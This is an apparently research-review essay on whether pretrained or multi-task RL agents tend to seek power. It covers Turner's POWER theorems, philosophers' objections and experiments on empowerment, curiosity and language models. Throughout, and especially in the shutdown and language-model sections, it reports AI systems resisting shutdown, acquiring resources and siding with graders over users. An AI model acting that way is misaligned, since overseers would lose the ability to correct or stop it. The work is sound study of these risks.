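| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the start, the agent's power is the expected best of one draw, then of three, then of five, although the agent hasn't moved.

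Learning can also change which action counts as seeking power. Going left gives the agent more usable power before it learns the hidden actions, but going right gives it more afterwards. A designer who only teaches an agent skills may therefore change where it would go if something else later led it to seek power.

Whether an agent gains power by learning or by moving also depends on what counts as its state. If the state includes what the agent knows, and the agent chooses what to practice, then practicing a new route is itself a move to a more powerful state. Turner and colleagues accept that an agent with limited knowledge can gain power either by learning or by moving. But an agent has a reason to practice in order to gain power only if its objective gives it credit for what it will later be able to do.

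### Whether a good position lasts until the task arrives

An agent that will start its task from wherever it happens to be should wait in the state with the highest average optimal value, as the derivation for delayed rewards showed. A reset removes this reason. Suppose a very patient agent has chosen a branch of the fork, and with probability r someone moves it back to the start before its task arrives. Its expected POWER is then

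- r × 4/5 + (1 − r) × 3/4 if it chose the triple branch,
- r × 4/5 + (1 − r) × 1/2 if it chose the single branch.

The triple branch is worth (1 − r)/4 more than the other branch. Without resets, the difference is 1/4. If a reset is certain, the branches are worth the same, and the agent shouldn't give up any reward to be on one rather than the other.

Most training in simulators uses resets, but a reset removes an agent's reason to seek power only if it happens after the agent acts and before its task begins.

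| Training arrangement | Does choosing the triple branch raise the return on later tasks? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent practices, and every task begins from a fixed start | No |
| Each episode has a waiting period, then a task, then a reset | Yes |
| The agent is never reset, and tasks keep arriving | Yes, if it is still at the branch head when a task arrives |

In the last arrangement, the learning algorithm must also credit early actions with rewards from later tasks. A household robot might wash a jar, which then stays clean for whoever needs it next. If training counts only the reward for the current task, the robot gets no reward for washing the jar.

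Some objectives teach an agent to seek power by rewarding powerful positions directly, whether or not those positions are ever useful. An agent that earns a bonus for the empowerment of each state it visits will learn to take the triple branch even if every episode ends in a reset and no task ever follows. The same is true of an agent trained on the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues.

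Without automatic resets, a reset can be worth seeking. An agent that has settled in an end state has a POWER of 1/2, while a very patient agent at the start has 4/5. If the settled agent could press a button to return to the start, doing so would be power-seeking. Being switched off for good lowers POWER instead. So an agent that prepares for unknown rewards need only resist interruptions that leave it with fewer prospects than it has now.

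### What most reward functions favor

Once an agent knows its reward, it no longer needs to prepare for others. It may still take the triple branch because its task is there. Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the chance that the action is optimal for a reward drawn from D. With independent uniform rewards, taking the triple branch has an optimality probability of 3/4 for a very patient agent, because that is the chance that its best end state is on that branch. A very impatient agent compares only the rewards of the two branch heads, so the probability is 1/2.

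Their Proposition 6.9 gives a more general result. It compares two actions available in the same state. Suppose that, after some states swap names, every future open to the agent after the second action is also open to it after the first. Two conclusions follow, each under its own condition:

1. If the agent can't return to its present state after the second action, then the first action leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions.
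2. If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond these two actions only by taking one of them, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward distributions.

"Most" again means at least half of those members of each orbit that favor one side or the other. The fork meets both conditions because its branches are one-way and share no states. The proposition holds at every discount rate, but few environments contain such exact copies.

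Theorem 6.13 needs less symmetry because it concerns an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent eventually either stays in one state or moves among several forever. Turner and colleagues compare two sets of these long-run patterns. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and the two share no states with any other pattern that might be best, then the agent tends to end up in a pattern from the larger set, regardless of how long it takes to get there.

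The theorem applies to shutdown. An agent that has been switched off stays off, so shutdown leads to only one long-run outcome. If the agent could otherwise settle in any of 1,000 states, and all the rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one of every 1,001 ways of assigning those rewards to the states. However, the theorem covers only where an agent settles, not what it does on the way there. A robot may idle in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else, even though it is unlikely to settle there. Shutdown is different because the agent can't pass through it to reach another state.

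### When seeking power is a detour

Despite these results, optimal agents do not always tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3.

In a small environment with these numbers, the agent can step from the start onto a landing or go straight to a junction. It can stay on the landing for good or walk on to the junction. At the junction it must choose between end states b and c. All rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent is very patient.

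An agent at the landing can settle in any of three places, and an agent at the junction in either of two, which gives the POWER values of 3/4 and 2/3. An agent waiting for its reward should therefore go to the landing. But once it knows its reward, it should go there only if the landing is the best of the three places, which happens with probability 1/3. Otherwise the landing is a detour on the way to b or c.

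Turner and colleagues explain the difference by saying that optimality probability measures something like the median of optimal value, and POWER the mean. In this environment, always going to the landing first is wrong more often than always going straight to the junction, but it loses much less overall. Going to the landing first loses an average of 1/4 of a point, once, while going straight to the junction loses an average of 1/12 of a point at every step, forever.

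An agent that learned during pretraining to wait on the landing would take an unnecessary detour in two thirds of its later tasks, but training on those tasks would give it only a weak incentive to stop.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Real agents seldom find optimal policies, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. The property applies to procedures that take a parameter, such as a reward function, and produce a choice. Such a procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a fixed permutation of the parameter turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B.

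Suppose n permutations each turn every setting that favors A into one that favors B, and no two of them ever produce the same setting from settings that favor A. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. The proof extends the earlier pairing argument by giving each setting that favors A its own n partners. In the fork, if the agent goes to the end state with the highest reward, n = 3, because the reward of a can be swapped with that of b, c or d. The first paper left open whether more such swaps guarantee a stronger tendency, and this result answers that question.

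An agent that always goes to a, whatever its reward, isn't retargetable, but one that always takes the triple branch meets the definition trivially because it has no setting that favors a. The theorem therefore covers both an agent that takes the triple branch because its task is there and one that takes it out of habit, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items in a series of rooms. A learning algorithm called DQN didn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of item values could make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, may stay in the first room and take the key there if a key is worth more than a sword. Swapping the two values makes it leave for the sword.

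They speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable because they can learn to reach more outcomes. If so, skills learned in pretraining could lead to more power-seeking later, even without any reward for power. In the fork, a patient agent takes the triple branch for half of its tasks when it knows only the routes to a and b, and for three quarters of them once it knows all four routes.

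But the count depends on what the agent's goals are about. Suppose the player has five possible first moves, and all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If rewards depend on the first move, most of them favor dying. If they depend on the screen the player sees much later, most favor the ladder, because a living player can reach far more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider goals about immediate actions less worrying, though also less useful. To apply the theorem to a trained agent, one would first have to find out which kind of goal it has.

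### Whether later training removes a habit

None of these theorems describes how an agent changes when someone retrains it. Suppose that after pretraining, an agent takes the single branch once in 1,000 attempts on average, and its new task gives a reward only at a, which it can reach only by that branch. There is a 37% chance that it never tries the branch in 1,000 practice attempts. In that case, it never receives the reward, and training has no success to reinforce. An agent that still took the single branch once in 20 attempts would almost certainly find the reward in as many attempts.

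*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found this pattern in models trained on records of games. A key usually worked in these games, but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in the records showed the switch, reinforcement learning taught the models to use it where it helped, and closed 83% of the gap to the best policy. When the switch was rarer, the same training strengthened the familiar choice and did more harm than good. A power-seeking habit may therefore last because the agent has stopped trying anything else, even if the new task clearly rewards the alternative.

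Small initial differences can also grow during reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this rich-get-richer effect and argues for checking what a model has learned from pretraining before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that agents want power so much that they would sacrifice everything else that matters to them.

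This is a good objection to predictions about agents with many values, but it has less force when an agent's only objective is readiness. Such an agent can weigh power only against what the reward functions in D contain. Its objective penalizes robbing banks only if some of those functions do, and robbery will lower its average optimal value if a large share of them penalize it heavily.

Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seizing control. An agent that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to avoid being switched off, but an agent that avoids being switched off doesn't necessarily want to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

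One of Thorstad's objections uses an imagined place called Dreamland. He starts with an environment in which most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, then replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions favor going in. Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument can either accept that agents would go to Dreamland, which makes the danger easy to avoid, or say that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, which means counting states was never a good way to predict behavior.

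For pretraining, the right answer depends on D, the distribution from which the reward is drawn. If a designer really draws an independent uniform reward for each of Dreamland's 1,000 states, an agent that enters has a POWER of 1000/1001, so an agent waiting for its reward should enter. If the states always share one reward, its POWER there is only 1/2. Dreamland therefore shows that the choice of distribution matters, but it doesn't show that preparing for an unknown reward never favors power.

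Thorstad's last objection is to treating permutations of an agent's values as evidence of how it is likely to behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values produces someone who would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. Nor does adding many other crimes to the list make him more likely to commit one. Likewise, if an agent's training reliably teaches it to prefer shutdown to harming people, it doesn't matter how many reassignments of its values would make it prefer harming people.

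During pretraining on random rewards, however, the agent actually trains on the reassigned rewards, some favoring a and others favoring b, c or d, in proportions set by D. Thorstad's objection applies fully later, when the agent has one task that somebody chose for a reason. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Counting permutations can't support that claim, because it is about how well designers do their job.

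The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is skeptical for other reasons. As Thorstad reports, Gallow accepts that very intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but points out that disempowering people could also close options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns that some definitions make power trivially useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your goals without giving anything up.

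Tarsney thinks a useful core remains. He considers agents whose goals are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favored in advance, and no set of goals is ruled out. If one position offers every possibility that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If its range of possibilities extends beyond the other's in every direction, practically every agent that cares about anything will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. A resource that makes success at any goal more likely would have this effect.

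Few real choices are so clear. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, which leaves each of the rest at 1/6.

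| What the agent values | Expected utility, ruling one out | Expected utility, boosting one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent whose task rewards every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent whose task rewards only one outcome wants a better chance of reaching it. Permuting the outcomes changes neither result, so even a designer with no favorites among the outcomes has to decide how many of them future tasks will reward.

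Tarsney expects the idea that agents converge on seeking power to predict behavior best for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome. When many agents compete, pursuing power is risky and closes off other options, so the prediction is weaker. He also notes that power needn't come at anyone's expense. For example, if each friend in a group would accept whatever pizza toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza.

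### Turner's later reservations

Turner now criticizes how people use his theorems. He and Tadepalli had already warned in a footnote to their paper that capable learning algorithms don't necessarily produce agents that try to maximize reward. Reward changes a network during training, but the network may pursue something other than reward in new situations. An optimal policy for a reward function may therefore be a poor model of what training on that function produces.

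Turner's memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejects a common counting argument that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that hide their real aims. The argument is that many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than not. Turner replies that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Nearly all the functions that fit a training set of 992 addition problems give wrong answers to the remaining problems, yet networks trained on such problems do learn to add. He now considers both of his papers on power to be irrelevant counting arguments too.

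Commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* replied that people who make counting arguments about schemers don't usually mean to count functions. They agreed with Turner that pretraining followed by a little reinforcement learning from human feedback probably wouldn't produce a schemer. But one asked about a case he had left out, in which developers train a model for a very long time in rich environments and reward it only for outcomes.

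Turner's criticism affects some claims about pretraining more than others. We can work out without counting networks that an agent earns more from the triple branch when its tasks are random and arrive late. But we need evidence about networks to conclude that an agent trained this way has come to want power, or that it will still take the triple branch when its task is at a.

### Language models and training on many tasks

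A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of recorded text. If the state is the text so far and the action is the model's prediction, the next state depends only on the recorded text, not on the prediction. No prediction leads to a state with more POWER than any other prediction would, so this training can't directly reward the model for moving to powerful states.

Pretraining can make a model far more capable than an untrained network when someone later gives it a task and lets it write text or use a computer. The recorded text also describes people who pursue money and influence, and a model may learn to imitate them. But that tendency would come from the content of the text, not from preparing for an unknown reward.

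Thorstad thinks language models' grasp of morality makes drastic misunderstandings of a goal less likely. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognize the problem when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do after long training to achieve results.

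Reinforcement learning on many tasks comes closer to the setting of the theorems, because the model's actions affect what happens next. A trait can spread in this training even if it isn't part of the reward function. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is proportional to the trait's covariance with success. In a simulated policy, a trait that merely accompanied good actions spread, one that accompanied bad actions became rarer, and one that never appeared couldn't change.

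In the fork, let p be the share of attempts in which the agent takes the triple branch. Suppose it has to choose a branch before it can read its task, but then picks the best end state available. With uniform rewards, the covariance between taking the triple branch and earning reward is

p × (1 − p) × (3/4 − 1/2).

This is positive unless p is 0 or 1, so the habit spreads. If the agent can read its task first, training can push it towards the triple branch for some tasks and away from that branch for others. The agent will then learn a general habit only to the extent that it treats different tasks alike.

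Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. The framework is meant to identify which parts of training make unwanted traits more common, so that developers can change those parts. Task variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to develop reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to get reward instead of just behaving in ways that earn it. In its toy model, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

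Some simple arithmetic shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than the special trick for each task, and every update on a task doubles the weight of whatever works there. After 20 updates on one task, the general strategy is still 1,000 times rarer than the trick. If the developer spreads the 20 updates evenly over ten tasks, the general strategy doubles 20 times and each trick only twice. The general strategy is then about 260 times as common as any one trick. (This assumes that a rare strategy gets enough tries to benefit from every update, which the example of the key and the hammer shows can fail.)

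Gaining access, money or computing power could be a general strategy of this kind if it helps with many tasks. The agent would do it less if it wasted time or if the reward penalized it. If every task starts in a fresh copy of the environment, anything the agent gains is useful only until the task ends. Training could then teach the agent to gather resources early in a task, but would give it no direct reason to keep them afterwards. It would have such a reason only if the resources carried over to later tasks and training credited its earlier actions with the later rewards.

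## What agents trained without a task have been observed to do

In theory, an agent will learn to seek power in pretraining if its objective rewards powerful positions, and it may or may not keep doing so once it has a task. Experiments in small grid worlds support the prediction about pretraining, but hardly anyone has tested what happens after the agent is given a task.

### Where POWER is highest in a maze

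In a small grid world, one can work out the POWER of every cell directly from its definition, without training an agent.

Suppose rewards are independent and uniform, and at each step the agent can move to a neighboring cell or stay put. A very short-sighted agent's POWER then depends only on how many cells it could be in after one step. It is about 4/5 at a junction of three corridors, where the agent could be in four cells, 3/4 inside a corridor, where it could be in three, and 2/3 at a dead end, where it could be in two. With γ = 0.01, all the three-way junctions in a maze therefore have about the same POWER, wherever they are. With γ = 0.99, POWER is highest in a few cells near the center of the maze, because an agent there is never far from the best cell.

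Far-sighted agents gain little POWER by heading for the center. An agent three steps from a better cell can walk there, so with γ = 0.99 its POWER is at most 0.03 lower than it would be in that cell. For a short-sighted agent, the gap between a junction and a dead end is 0.13. A heat map hides this difference if its color scale runs from that map's lowest value to its highest. In a maze where it can always turn back, a far-sighted agent has nearly the same POWER everywhere. Large differences come from changes it can't undo, such as taking a branch of the fork or being switched off for good.

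### An agent that fetches a key

Ji and colleagues trained an agent to go where it had the most control, which they measured by empowerment rather than POWER. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a 5 × 5 grid with walls. A key at the top of the hallway lets it into parts of the grid it can't otherwise enter. The researchers first used full knowledge of the grid to compute the empowerment of every state, counting the same position with and without the key as two states. The agent then learned by trial and error, and its only reward at each step was the empowerment of the state it was in.

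One agent trained without a task learned to walk up a hallway, pick up a key and come back to the middle square. In an open grid with no key, a similar agent went straight to the middle and stayed there.

This is roughly power-seeking in the everyday sense, since the agent acquired a tool before it had any use for it. But fetching the key was in effect the agent's task, because holding it raised the reward at every later step. The experiment therefore confirms that holding a tool increases empowerment, and that an ordinary learning algorithm will fetch tools when someone has already calculated their value. The agent was never given a separate task afterwards, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would keep fetching keys it didn't need.

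If the agent were later given a task, holding the key would help it less than its behavior suggests. An agent in the middle square without the key can fetch it and return in five steps, so with independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.99, already holding the key adds at most about 0.05 to the agent's POWER.

The discount rate affects empowerment in much the same way as POWER. Ji and colleagues also computed empowerment in an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall with a narrow opening. It was high in the opening and in the middle of each half with γ = 0.5, but only the opening stood out with γ = 0.95.

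### Learning a task after learning to seek options

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, agents first learned to maximize the empowerment of the states they visited in a grid world. They then learned to reach a goal cell in the same grid, in episodes of 32 steps. For the simpler algorithms, the researchers trained a separate agent for every possible goal, with 835 runs per algorithm. The table compares the pretrained agents with agents that learned from scratch.

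| Learning algorithm | Effect of pretraining on later learning |
| --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | Faster |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Faster |
| Actor-critic | Faster, by a smaller margin |
| DQN | Faster, with better final performance |
| PPO | No clear difference |

The researchers suspect that pretraining on empowerment makes learning less noisy, which would explain why it did little for PPO, an algorithm that already reduces noise well. The pretraining may also help for a simpler reason, which is that an agent that begins each episode by heading for a central cell and explores from there will probably find most goals sooner than one that explores from wherever it starts.

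The results for different horizons fit this second explanation fairly well. With a horizon of one step, empowerment is the same in every cell that isn't next to a wall. With a horizon of 32 steps, it is nearly the same everywhere, because the agent can reach almost any cell in that time. Neither horizon gives the agent much reason to head for the center, and horizons in between helped later learning more. To separate the two explanations, one could pretrain another agent to walk to the same central cell for an ordinary reward.

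The researchers also tried a policy that uses its options without looking for places that have more of them. In each state, it chooses actions so that the outcome carries as much information as possible about which action it chose. Agents that started from this policy learned faster than those that started from scratch, but slower than those trained to seek empowerment. I wouldn't take this as evidence that seeking power works better than learning skills. If the policy looks one step ahead in a deterministic grid, it moves almost at random, but wastes fewer steps bumping into walls. An agent that had learned a range of skills would have been a stronger comparison.

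The experiments measured how fast the agents' returns rose, but not whether a trained agent still went through the middle on its way to a goal, so they also don't show whether the habit lasted.

### Curiosity and survival in video games

The best-known example of an agent that seemed to value survival without any reward for it comes from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). The study trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, using only a reward for surprise. A neural network predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent earned more reward the worse the prediction was. It never received the game's score.

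They also hid the signal that normally marks the end of an episode, because this signal can reveal the goal of a game. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, giving an agent a point for every step it stays alive is enough to teach it to score highly. Without the signal, the agent experiences death as an ordinary transition back to the start of the game.

The agents avoided dying even though they were trained without a task. With the better of two ways of processing images, they also scored higher than a player acting at random in 75% of the Atari games.

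Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent avoids dying because death sends it back to the start, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little curiosity reward there. This explanation doesn't involve power. In *Breakout*, a long rally produces increasingly complicated patterns of bricks, while a new game restores the same full wall.

Survival, novelty and power usually go together in such games, but not always. A power-seeking agent should prefer a restart to staying stuck in one of the fork's end states. A curious agent in the fork would take the triple branch about three times in four while the four end states were equally unfamiliar. Once it could predict all four, it would have no preference, whereas an agent rewarded for empowerment would keep taking the triple branch.

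Another environment, a maze containing a television that the agent controls, separates novelty from power more directly. The agent can keep surprising itself by changing what is on the screen, without making any progress through the maze. It earns plenty of reward this way but becomes no better prepared for a task elsewhere in the maze.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Some agents learn to increase another agent's power rather than their own. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, whose theorem linked empowerment to a person's reward, also tested an assistant that didn't know what the person wanted. The assistant's reward was the person's effective empowerment.

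In one test, the assistant could move blocks out of the way of a simulated person walking to a goal. With two blocks, an older empowerment method called AvE did about as well as the new method and learned faster. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The other test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A model that imitated human players stood in for the person. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

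| Kitchen | Maximizing her effective empowerment | Inferring her reward | AvE | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant beat the random one by 21% to 40%. It may have done this by following the person's lead rather than giving her more options. In one kitchen, it waited until she had put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. AvE estimates what a person could bring about by acting at random, whereas effective empowerment depends on what she actually does. The result could mean that giving people's chosen actions more effect helps more than widening their choices. Or the new method's estimates may simply be better, since AvE's are known to be less reliable in complicated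 environments.

Both tests had only one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. In its 5 × 5 grids, a user and a bystander each walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and an assistant moves boxes that can block either of them. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead, and others to help with the user's apparent goal. Neither objective included the bystander.

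The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than it would have had beside an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push neighboring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighboring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
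| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these numbers are weaker evidence than they look for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. The paper defines disempowerment as any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. If the experiments applied that definition unchanged, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would disempower it in roughly half the layouts. Only the 96% is far above that, and the 27% and 31% would suggest that those assistants helped the bystander more often than they harmed it.

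The evidence of harm is more convincing in particular layouts. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another left the bystander walled into a corner because the user never needed to go there.

The assistant that froze the bystander in nearly every layout was pursuing a specific goal. The assistant that kept the user's options open had the same abilities but did the least harm. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because it estimated the user's empowerment by imagining a bystander who moved at random, so it planned around the bystander's movements instead of stopping them. If so, the low harm depends on how the bystander was modeled and might not hold under a different model.

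They also rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. That share is much higher than in the table, so the layouts or the way of counting must have differed. Rewarding the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

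### Language models at different stages of training

The closest experiment on language models compares versions of one model saved during training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model trained first on example answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. They gave each version the same 76 prompts, on themes such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behavior. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answers showed reasoning of that kind.

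| Stage | Answers with such reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

So more reinforcement learning didn't steadily produce more of this reasoning. Over half of the initial rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is doubtful, because it is the highest of 13 intermediate versions and a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of that version's answers. The fall is better supported. Between the first and last versions in the table, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and 3 started, and the reasoning also declined in a larger model from the same family.

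Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behavior to whatever solves checkable problems. They ruled out the possibility that the trend came from how menacingly the prompts were worded. Another possible explanation is that they cut answers off after 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If reinforcement learning taught the model to think for longer, more of its answers may have been cut off before it proposed doing anything. The test also scored only what the model wrote, and the model had no off-switch or resources to act on.

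A related experiment found the opposite trend for a different trait, reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The effect didn't appear when vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, but the two models differ in too many ways to say why. Wanting to please a grader isn't the same as wanting power, although power might sometimes help a model please its grader.

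Tests that give finished models real tools come closer to measuring power-seeking. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) put models in seven simulated office tasks and recorded behavior such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the cases of such behavior, and three of the tasks accounted for 85%, so it evidently depends a lot on the model and the situation. But finished models differ in data, size and safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

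### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to vary only the task-free phase, or only the variety of training tasks, and then measure how often agents avoid shutdown or gather resources. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) does compare six pretraining objectives in one environment, sampling 50 paths from each agent at four points in its training to study how the agents explored. One could also score those paths by the POWER of the states they reach. *Physics of RL* makes a prediction about task variety and reward-seeking, but bases it on a mathematical model rather than trained agents.

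The grid with the key would do for a first test. Several groups of agents would get the same amount of experience, and only their first phase would differ:

- no pretraining, with the extra experience spent on the final task;
- reward for the empowerment of each state visited;
- skill learning by mutual information, always from the same start;
- reward for surprise;
- many random tasks, each announced at the start of an episode;
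- the same random tasks, each announced after a delay.

All the agents would then train on one task that doesn't need the key, such as staying at the bottom of the hallway. An agent that fetched the key and came back would lose eight steps of reward, or about 8% of its return with γ = 0.99. The experimenter would count how many agents still fetched the key and measure how much training it took before they stopped.

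The last two groups are the most useful to compare, because they practice the same tasks and differ only in whether they have a reason to prepare before they know which task is coming. If the agents with delayed tasks kept fetching the key for longer, the difference would be hard to attribute to better skills. Repeating the experiment with narrower and wider sets of tasks would test the effect of task variety.

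A version with shutdown needs one more control because of what happened in the video games. Some agents would face an off-switch that leads to a familiar dead end, and others would face one that leads to a dead end they had never seen. A curious agent should avoid the first switch and try the second, while an agent that had learned to protect its options should avoid both.
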